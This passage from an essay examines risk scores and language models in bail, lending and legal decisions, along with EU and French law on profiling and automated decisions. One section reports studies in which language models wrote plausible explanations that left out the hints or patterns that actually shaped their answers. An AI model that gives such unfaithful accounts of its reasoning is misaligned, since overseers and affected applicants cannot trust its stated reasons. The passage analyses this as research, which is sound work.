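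*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges had many cases and few resources, and they had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, all under public scrutiny. The paper reports that they invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions that eased these pressures.

A judge who puts a score of 5 on the record only when it supports an ankle monitor is not deferring to the score. The defendant may then devote his appeal to challenging a number that had little to do with the outcome, and the appeal court will also find it hard to tell whether the score influenced the decision. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges to give reasons for a sentence that are independent of the score, but a judge who can choose when to mention the score can presumably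 also choose other reasons to fit her decision.

The court's written warnings about COMPAS may not help much either. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021), who showed participants the same warnings and found that they had "no significant effect" on decisions. It is unclear which way a warning should move people who already relied little on the score.

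Researchers disagree about how often people defer to scores. Solove and Matsumi conclude from a range of studies that people readily defer to automated systems and overlook their errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges do so, and think the falling use of scores in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. For judges, their view has better support, because it rests on real court cases. But judges are unusual because they are used to making up their own minds and, in most places, nobody can order them to follow a score. A clerk who has to explain every override to a supervisor may behave differently. *Judging Risk*, which reports sentencing data and a survey of judges, found highly variable use of risk assessment among judges and divided attitudes towards it.

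### When a forecast changes what people care about

Seeing a forecast might change how a person evaluates a case even if she doesn't defer to it. The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen found this effect in a 2021 experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The researchers estimated how participants weighed risk against other goals, with and without an algorithm's risk estimate.

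Seeing the estimate changed how participants weighed risk. In the bail task, they became more sensitive to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. Their predictions became more accurate, but the change in their priorities counteracted the benefit.

This casts some doubt on the idea that machines can supply facts without changing people's values. The percentage was purely descriptive, and nobody told the participants that risk mattered more than a family's need for a new roof, but only the risk had a number. A designer could respond by putting numbers on other things, such as the chance that a defendant will lose his job if he is detained. That seems sensible, though it gives the designer more influence over what people consider.

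Green and Chen's earlier experiments, from 2019, concerned only prediction. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimate predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. Green and Chen presented the estimate in several ways, and in every case participants were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They relied on the estimate about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases.

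All these participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, so the effect sizes may not carry over to courts or banks. In a field experiment, a score seems to have made lenders work harder. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar, in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), randomised whether the credit committees of a bank that lends to small businesses received a credit score. Committees with scores got through more applications and referred fewer of them to managers. They also put in more effort when they only knew that a score would arrive later, so they could not have been deferring to it. Apparently they were more careful because they knew they would soon have something to compare their judgement with.

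### The same risk in different words

Several experiments have held a risk constant and changed only how it was worded. In 2000 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, and 41% refused. The likely reason is that "20 of every 100" makes people picture the violent patients.

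In 2011, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John similarly found that participants who read that a man had a 26% probability of violence generally chose to commit him to hospital, while those who read that he had a 74% probability of no violence generally chose to release him.

Each of these statements is descriptive, and each pair expresses the same risk, so Robbins's rule would allow any of them. But whoever chooses the wording may still determine whether the patient goes home. Giving both numbers, as in "26 of 100 similar people were violent and 74 were not", might reduce the effect and takes almost no extra effort.

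Verbal risk categories have a stronger effect than numbers, at least on laypeople. In *Same Score, Different Message* (2014), Jorge Varela, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sexual offender and his score on Static-99R, one of the tools that Dutch probation officers use. The score was either low or high, and was presented as a risk category, a comparison with other offenders, or a reoffending rate. Among participants given a category, those who saw the high score thought the offender was riskier than those who saw the low score did. There was no clear difference among participants given a comparison or a rate.

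This is good evidence that the label "high risk" influences people in a way that a percentage does not, which is one of Robbins's worries. But the participants who got percentages hardly did better. In effect, they saw two men with very different scores and failed to tell them apart. A reader who doesn't know whether 20% is a lot for a sexual offence can do little with that description. The average rate for such offenders would probably help her more than either the percentage alone or the label.

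A recommendation differs from both because it can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the risk. The Kentucky judges already knew the scores. This suggests that removing a label would leave a reader to interpret the number herself, while removing a recommendation would also leave her to answer for the decision alone.

### Evidence for and against, without advice

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a form of decision support that avoids both labels and recommendations. The system starts from the options or hypotheses a person is considering and presents the evidence for and against each one, which the person then weighs. Miller calls this "evaluative AI", although the person does the evaluating. He argues that recommendations let people only accept or reject them, which encourages people either to follow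 the machine blindly or to ignore it.

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate each fact's weight of evidence, which is how much it changes the odds. Suppose 30% of a bank's past defaulters had missed two earlier payments, compared with 10% of the borrowers who repaid. That record triples an applicant's odds of default. On the imaginary bank's scale, where every 20 points double the odds, it counts for 32 points against her. Suppose also that 60% of those who repaid had held the same job for five years, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A steady job then multiplies her odds of repayment by 1.5, which counts for 12 points in her favour. Seeing the two figures side by side might prompt a loan officer to ask why the applicant missed the payments, whereas a score of 540 would not.

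In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared a system that showed evidence for and against each hypothesis with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. Participants who used the first system made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups and relied less on the machine. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject the machine's help when it was right. The results are encouraging, but Miller was testing his own proposal, so a replication by people with no stake in it would be useful. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the approach to photographs of skin, showing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

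A diagnosis suits this format well because it is a claim of fact. A dark, irregular edge is evidence of melanoma whatever anyone's values are. Bail is harder because the options are to release or to detain, and a 20% chance of rearrest is evidence for detention only to somebody who already thinks 20% is too high. If the software lists the 20% under "reasons to detain", it has made the evaluation it was supposed to leave to the judge. It could instead list evidence for and against the prediction that the defendant will be rearrested, and leave the judge to decide whether to detain him.

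The other difficulty is that reading two columns of evidence takes longer than reading a number, and the judges who most need help have the most cases to hear. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale, which would include most consumer loans. A loan officer in a hurry could also add up the weights. If the facts are independent of each other among both defaulters and repayers, the sum and the starting odds give her the ordinary score.

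### Frequent overrides and good ones

In Dane County, commissioners went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and Kentucky's judges ignored theirs so often that the reform faded. These figures show that judges don't automatically follow the machine. People who cite them as proof that human oversight works are claiming too much, because the figures don't measure whether defendants or anyone else were better off as a result.

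Judges' decisions are hard to compare with the software's because a court never learns what a detained person would have done if released. Economists have partly solved this by studying courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges there see similar defendants, so the people whom lenient judges release show roughly how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Each judge can then be compared with the software at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 14 of them. If releasing the 70 with the lowest scores would have led to 11 rearrests, her departures from the ranking led to three more. A stricter judge who releases only the 50 lowest scorers does exactly as well as the software. The comparison therefore measures a judge's mistakes in ranking people, regardless of how much risk she considers acceptable.

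Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang applied this approach to 62 judges. In a 2023 version of their paper, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the version published in 2025 to describe what seemed to separate the two groups. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how they will behave. With so few judges, these patterns are only suggestive.

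In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test. They found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average.

In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make commissioners' decisions more accurate, and that commissioners did not necessarily override it correctly. But following it every time would have been worse, because more people who would have caused no trouble would have been given cash bail. Commissioners did better than the tool alone if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1. These results, published in a journal in September 2025, were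 still based on the interim data.

The conflict with the findings on the 62 judges may be smaller than it looks. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. A stricter rule will recommend bail for more harmless people even if it ranks everyone by risk equally well, so some of the tool's extra errors probably come from where local officials set the cutoffs in the matrix. The Dane County comparison doesn't remove this difference, as comparing judges at the same release rate does. The commissioners were therefore partly overriding the local officials' evaluation, and they may have been right to.

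People can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied staff at a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some miscalculated risk scores. Nobody had warned the staff, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could read the allegations and the family's records as well as the score. Access to this other information probably matters more than general vigilance, since a person who sees only the score cannot tell that it is wrong.

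People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that telling people the right answer after each case can help them judge how accurate they and the AI are. Courts and banks provide this feedback for some decisions but not others. A judge who releases a man against the software's advice will hear about it if he is rearrested. If she detains a man whom the software rated as safe, she can't find out whether he would have come back to court and harmed no one. A loan officer likewise sees which approved loans go bad, but can't see which of the applicants she refused would have repaid. Experience will therefore tend to make both of them stricter, whether or not they should be.

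A bank can correct this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and counting how many repay, though it loses money on the loans that go bad. A court can hardly release people at random to see what they do, so its best substitute is to compare strict judges with lenient ones and show the judges the results.

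## Language models that write assessments

A scorecard can print only the outputs its designers listed, such as a number, a band or the word "decline". A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it can produce almost any sentence. A bank that asks one to summarise a loan file might get "missed two payments" or "has a careless attitude to debt". Someone can keep a scorecard to description by checking a short list once, but a developer who wants to do the same with a language model has to rule out value judgements in sentences that nobody has written yet.

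### Instructions, formats and filters

The simplest method is an instruction, such as "State facts from the file and do not assess the applicant". This makes some sentences less likely but none impossible, and a developer has to test it to find out how well it works. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and varied the order of the evidence for and against the defendant. The order affected judgements of guilt, though less with the newer model, and better prompts did not reliably prevent this. But Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, found that simple changes to the prompt reduced racial gaps in mortgage recommendations. Neither group tested an instruction to describe without evaluating, but their results give little reason to assume that such an instruction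 would work without testing it.

A fixed answer format is stricter. Before producing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software can block those that don't fit the format. In an experiment on mortgages, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*) blocked everything except the letters A and B. The model could not have written "careless", however high its score, but every answer it could give was still an evaluation, because A meant approval and B meant refusal.

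A bank could instead permit only factual fields, such as "payments missed in the past two years". The model would then work much like a scorecard, and the bank would lose the main advantage of a language model, its ability to report things that no form has a field for. If the designer adds a field for "other relevant information", the model can write anything there.

Factual fields can also contain prejudiced answers. The origin of a deposit is a matter of fact, but a language model may judge it by the payer's surname, which is poor evidence. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of language models on mortgage work, inserted payments into bank statements, varied the payer's name and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across seven models, only 15.7% of payments from English names were flagged as possibly foreign, and the paper describes the bias against non-English names as extreme. Models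 from Chinese companies showed this bias against Chinese names too.

A filter checks the text after the model has written it. A list of banned words would catch "irresponsible" but miss "has not missed a payment this month, so far". It would also delete "reported a suspicious transaction to her bank", which if anything counts in the applicant's favour. A second language model might be better at recognising what a sentence implies, but somebody would have to test it too.

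*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how writing style affects automated decisions on consumer complaints about American financial firms. Two language models, told to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Complaints in styles that suggested a college education or higher status got slightly more generous remedies. When GPT-4o-mini first rewrote every complaint in one plain style, the gap in its remedies shrank by 94% for education and 87% for status, and its decisions still responded to the facts. But the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

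Rewriting can also change facts. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and the other did so in 11.7%. A filter can work only on the text it receives, so, as Hill points out, no later check can restore a qualification that an earlier summary dropped.

### Two true summaries of one file

Suppose the bank's file on the applicant who scored 540 contains a dozen facts, and the bank asks a language model to summarise it in four sentences. It might produce this:

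"This person missed two payments last spring and was overdrawn in five of the past twelve months. They have moved house twice in three years and have worked for the same employer for six years."

Or it might produce this:

"This person has worked for the same employer for six years. They missed two payments last spring after a hospital stay and have since repaid them. They stayed out of overdraft in seven of the past twelve months and have £600 in savings."

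Everything in both summaries is true, and neither contains an evaluative word. Yet most loan officers would probably think better of the applicant after reading the second. It includes the hospital stay, the repayment and the savings, and leaves out the house moves. It says the applicant "stayed out of overdraft in seven" months instead of "overdrawn in five", which gives the same information but sounds like praise. It also opens with the applicant's steady job, while the first summary opens with a failure.

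Connecting words can also imply a judgement. "She has a steady job but missed two payments" and "she missed two payments but has a steady job" report the same facts, but the first sounds like a reason to refuse her a loan and the second like a reason to approve it. A filter that checked each fact separately would pass both.

The fuller line, "missed two payments after a hospital stay, since repaid", is fairer but not neutral. It implies that her illness caused the missed payments and excuses them, when the file may show only that one followed the other. A lender that cares only about the chance of default might consider the excuse irrelevant, though it would still want to know that she had repaid. Whoever includes the hospital stay has assumed that the reader should care about blame.

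A summary has to leave something out. Even with exactly one fact per sentence, a model writing four sentences could choose from the twelve facts in 495 ways and order each choice in 24, giving 11,880 possible summaries before any change in wording. The bank could reduce this freedom by fixing the items and their order for every applicant, and by requiring any missed payment to appear with its recorded reason and whether the applicant has since paid. People would then make most of the selection and could defend it. To find out how much the model's remaining choices matter, the bank could give different true summaries of the same file to different officers. If one summary led to many more refusals than another, the model's choices would be affecting who got a loan, even if every summary passed as descriptive.

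### Language models as underwriters

Bowen and colleagues asked language models for the lending decision itself, using real loan applications in which they changed only the applicant's race, stated directly or signalled through a name or location. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and the gaps were larger for riskier loans. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations closely matched real lenders' decisions, though this is reassuring only if those decisions were good.

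In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers told models the race of simulated applicants and asked them to set mortgage rates. Racial gaps were generally larger and more common when the model saw only a credit score than when it also saw income, loan amount and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Even with the additional information, gaps appeared in 23% of cases. If missing facts allow race to have more influence, a very short summary of a loan file may widen the gaps, even if one language model writes it and another reads it.

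Tripathy and Buckmann found no such gap. They gave Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, and it approved both groups at similar rates. But the model's internal calculations still differed depending on the name, and the researchers could reverse many decisions by amplifying this difference. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and applications differed. They suggest that a bank should test the model it plans to use on the kind of loans it makes, and that equal approval rates in one test do not guarantee equal treatment after someone changes the prompt or retrains the model.

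Comparing groups can also hide what happens to individuals. In Priest's study, the rates at which groups received money differed by no more than half a percentage point on complaints that the researcher had held back for the final test. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Changes to relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style, but among 10,000 people, even a 2.6% rate would mean 260 whose result depended on which of two versions they sent. Using Jev's probabilities instead of single labels hardly helped once each method awarded money equally often.

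### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent.

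Posner and Saran tried without success to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study that Claude drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Leaving sympathy out takes a position on which facts should count, even if a developer might regard it as successful restraint.

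A follow-up asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a road accident, a question that 61 federal judges had also answered. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, so not all language models apply rules strictly.

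Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. This is plausible for the war crimes case, but the experiment had no independent measure of a good outcome, and a judge who favours a likeable defendant may be biased. The argument explains the road accident results less well. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party there, so sympathy cannot account for the other 48%. Some of those judges may have used the discretion that a flexible legal standard allows. Others made mistakes, as Posner acknowledged in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026).

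A judge can also apply a rule while objecting to it. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* (2025), bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says she follows binding law even when it forces her to set a bad precedent, but may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and might urge the higher court to reconsider. A language model could easily write such a footnote, but the higher court would have less reason to take it seriously, because it would not come from someone with experience of how the rule had affected people.

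### Scoring against a rubric

Many uses of language models fall between stating facts and giving verdicts. For example, a bank might write a list of criteria and ask a model how well each application meets them. Hill's division of the work into prediction, evaluation, judgement and authorisation is useful because a bank can give a model one of these activities and keep the others.

For our applicant, the prediction is that 14% of similar borrowers default. Evaluation means checking her application against the bank's criteria and finding, for example, that it meets seven of the nine. Judgement means deciding whether illness should excuse a missed payment. Authorisation means committing the bank to the loan, on the view that the grounds are good enough. Hill argues that a machine may do the evaluation well without anyone having done the judgement. An application can satisfy every line of a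 rubric that omits something important, and a perfectly consistent evaluator will repeat the omission in every case.

Whether a model evaluates an applicant when it applies a rubric depends on how much the rubric leaves open. The criterion "Has held the same job for at least two years" leaves almost nothing open, so in Nagel's terms the model only characterizes the applicant by a standard that people have set. "Gives a reasonable explanation for missed payments" leaves much more open, because "reasonable" is a thick term and the bank hasn't said which explanations count as reasonable. If the model gives our applicant 4 out of 5 for her explanation, that score is evaluative, and the person who wrote the criterion can defend including it but can't defend the model's choice of score.

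One practical test is to have several careful people apply the rubric to the same files. If they nearly always agree, the rubric has probably settled how to judge the files, and the machine is applying its authors' evaluation. If they often disagree, the model has to settle cases that the rubric left open. The bank could reduce the disagreement by adding examples, such as counting a documented hospital stay as reasonable and a forgotten bill as not, but it would then be making those evaluations itself.

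Experience with grading exams supports this. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner observes that a more structured rubric brings a machine's grades closer to a particular professor's approach. This doesn't make the machine a better judge of essays, and a professor with different priorities would want different grades. One proposal is to use the machine as a check, with the professor rereading any exam where the two grades are far apart. A bank could likewise have its loan officers review again any application where their assessment is far from the machine's.

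Using more models adds less protection than their number suggests. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine language models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their combined answers carried about as much information as two independent votes. The study concerned language tasks, not loans, but nine models that read the same summary of our applicant would certainly share at least one weakness, because none of them would have the information the summary left out.

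The bank could also replace "reasonable" with a prediction of what most people would find reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by language models. The models reproduced some surprising patterns. For instance, people give more weight to whether someone behaved as others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, although legal textbooks teach the reverse. A model might therefore estimate whether most people would find an explanation reasonable. That estimate is descriptive, like a prediction of what most guards would call suspicious.

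Arbel suggests that judges could use such estimates to test their own intuitions, which seems a good use. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the related hope that evidence from language models about what legal words mean will make judges' decisions more objective. A judge still has to choose the question and decide how much the answer should count.

### Reasons that a machine can state

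Robbins's argument from justifying considerations depends on the claim that contemporary AI cannot provide the considerations behind its evaluations. Taken literally, that claim is hard to defend for language models. If a loan officer asks why a model recommends refusing our applicant, it can cite her two missed payments and the fact that the instalments would take a third of her income. The officer can check these considerations and judge whether they justify a refusal, whereas a score of 540 alone provides none.

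Some legal scholars would say that this only imitates giving reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes interpretation of the law by language models as an attractive facade with nothing behind it, because putting words on a page is not enough to make a legal interpretation legitimate. This may be right about a court's authority, but it doesn't show that the words are bad reasons. An officer can adopt a sound argument whatever produced it, just as she might adopt one from an anonymous letter.

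Robbins has a better reply, which is that we assess an evaluation by the considerations that actually led to it. A model that refuses an applicant because of her name and then writes about her missed payments would be like the manager who calls an employee lazy because of his accent. In his lecture, Posner raised the same concern about the reasons AI systems give, saying "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations". He added that models learn from judges' published opinions, which give the official justification for a decision and may leave out the judge's actual motivation.

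Experiments have found that language models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put hints about the answer into test questions. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are now old, and the tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not hold for a current model that assesses loans. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a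 model's stated reasons are complete.

The same method would work on loan files. A bank could submit each file twice, changing only the name, and compare both the recommendations and the reasons. If the model recommended refusal more often for one set of names, but cited only income and missed payments in both sets, its reasons would omit something that affected the results. The bank would need many pairs, because Priest's results show that an irrelevant change of wording can also reverse a decision. For the same reason, the test could reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants without showing why the model refused any particular one. Bowen and colleagues tested recommendations in roughly this way, as did Tripathy and Buckmann, but neither study tested whether the stated reasons matched the recommendations.

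Human reasons can fail the same test, and Cox argues that even honest judges do not always write down why they decided as they did. An applicant can at least question an officer, who may have to defend her answer to a manager or a court. Posner said in his lecture that he would want a person to decide even a case that could go either way, because others could then dispute the choice.

So stated reasons weaken Robbins's claim but do not refute it. They give the officer something to assess, but cannot alone show her that nothing else influenced the recommendation. That matters much less if she reads that our applicant missed two payments, opens the file, finds the hospital stay and decides how much the payments should count. But if she copies the model's paragraph into the refusal letter, the applicant may receive reasons that were neither the officer's own nor the basis of the model's recommendation.

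## How the law separates scoring, evaluation and decision

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant who scored 540 and she wants to object. In the European Union she has a right to an explanation of an automated decision, so it matters whether the software made the decision or only produced a score for a person who did. Most legal systems will let her correct a false fact but not an unfavourable opinion, so it also matters whether a score is a fact or an opinion. Legislators and courts have distinguished scoring, evaluating and deciding in several ways, few of which match Robbins's distinction between descriptive and evaluative outputs.

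### Why a prediction counts as an evaluation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulates profiling. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict things like their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

Under this definition, prediction is a form of evaluation. Robbins would let a machine report that 14% of borrowers similar to an applicant default. But a bank that calculates this figure from the applicant's file is profiling her, so a lender can't avoid the law on profiling by limiting its software to description.

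Sorting people by known characteristics, such as age, sex or height, is not necessarily profiling, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. It depends on the purpose. A business can sort its customers by age to get an overall picture of them without profiling them, as long as it doesn't predict or conclude anything about individual customers. A bank that sorts borrowers by age because younger ones default more often is profiling them.

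The same guidelines use speed cameras to distinguish profiling from automated decisions. If a camera photographs a speeding car and a computer issues the fine, the decision is automated but need not involve profiling. If the authorities tracked the driver's habits over time and set the fine accordingly, the decision would be based on profiling. Profiling can also occur without an automated decision. A bank that scores a loan applicant and passes the score to a loan officer has profiled the applicant, but may have left the decision to the officer.

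### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to be spared fully automated decisions, whether or not these involve profiling, if the decisions have legal effects or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

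In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered the defence that credit agencies fall outside this article because they send a number to a bank and the bank decides. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

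The CJEU divided Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges read the word broadly enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so they treated the second condition as met. They held that the third was met because the German court had found that banks refuse loans "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

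The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, because it had not made the decision. The bank could not give her one either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. German data protection law has a section on scoring, but the German court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it regulates how a score is used and not how it is produced. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

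Whether a score is a decision now depends on what its recipients do with it. Suppose an agency uses the same software to report a score of 14% to two lenders. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with that score, while the other reads their bank statements and refuses 40. The agency has probably made a decision about the first lender's applicants, but probably not about the second's. It may not know which lender relies more heavily on the score.

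This poses a difficulty for Robbins's rule, because the 14% is purely descriptive but works as a refusal for the first lender's applicants. Sparrow and Flenady had a similar worry about a machine that only supplied lists of targets. The court's approach addresses that worry better than a rule about wording would, because an agency can't get around it by removing words like "poor".

A weakness of this test is that scores and refusals can go together without one causing the other. In the Dane County bail trial, for example, commissioners mostly agreed with recommendations they had not seen. A lender might likewise have refused the same people after reading their files without the scores. To decide whether a lender draws strongly on a score, a national court should ideally ask what the lender would have done without it. That will often be easy to answer, because many lenders know little else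 about a stranger who applies online.

A 2023 EU consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, partly avoids the problem. It lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. She can also obtain an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

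### France, California and the word "solely"

France restricted automated evaluation long before the GDPR. Its 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. The law was less strict about administrative and private decisions, which could use such processing but not rest on it alone. The rule for courts is still in force in slightly different words, and it still isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

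The French rule comes closest to what Robbins wants because it reserves the assessment of behaviour for the judge. It would clearly stop a French court from sentencing a man because software had labelled him "high risk". It is less clear whether a judge may read the score and then give other reasons for the sentence. A sentence can rest on several grounds, and a lawyer could argue that the score was one of them if it affected the outcome. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Loomis*.

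The EU's 1995 data protection directive applied a similar idea to decisions in general, restricting those based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate" someone, for example her creditworthiness or conduct. The GDPR dropped that condition, so Article 22 now covers fully automated decisions with serious effects whether or not the software evaluates anybody. Profiling is the main example, but it is not required. EU law therefore now depends less on what kind of output a machine produces and more on whether a person took part in the decision.

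The GDPR does not cover criminal justice, which falls under a parallel directive from 2016. The directive bans decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A Dutch judge who reads an OxRec estimate and then passes sentence herself is well outside the ban.

In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule in October 2025. The ban gives workers a person to argue with, which matters if one believes, as Susienka does, that a person should bear the weight of such a decision. But a manager can comply by approving a list of AI-recommended firings without reviewing each one.

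Regulators have tried to prevent this by describing what the person must do. The EU guidelines require more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy regulations set similar conditions for significant decisions such as lending and hiring, and businesses have to comply from January 2027. Under these rules, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A business can easily write these conditions into a job description, but an outsider will find it much harder to check whether a loan officer with ninety files a day analysed any of them.

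### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. It would also have settled an argument about the word "necessary" by letting a bank claim that an automated refusal was necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision.

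The change matters because the present guidelines give the word a narrow meaning. A firm has to show that no less intrusive method would work as well, though the guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to make a first selection. Under the proposed reading, a bank with thirty applications a week could automate every decision, provided it offered human intervention afterwards. A person would then see only the cases in which an applicant complained.

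The member states have shifted position on the proposal to weaken Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had dropped it. But the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, has an explanatory passage that describes the article as a right and still allows a firm to automate a decision that a human could have made. It adds that a firm with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

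The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on the final text can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its position. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now.

The governments' position also covers the right of access, which people use to find out why a machine refused them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause damage. That should not affect a woman who asks once why she was refused a loan.

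### Explaining a refusal

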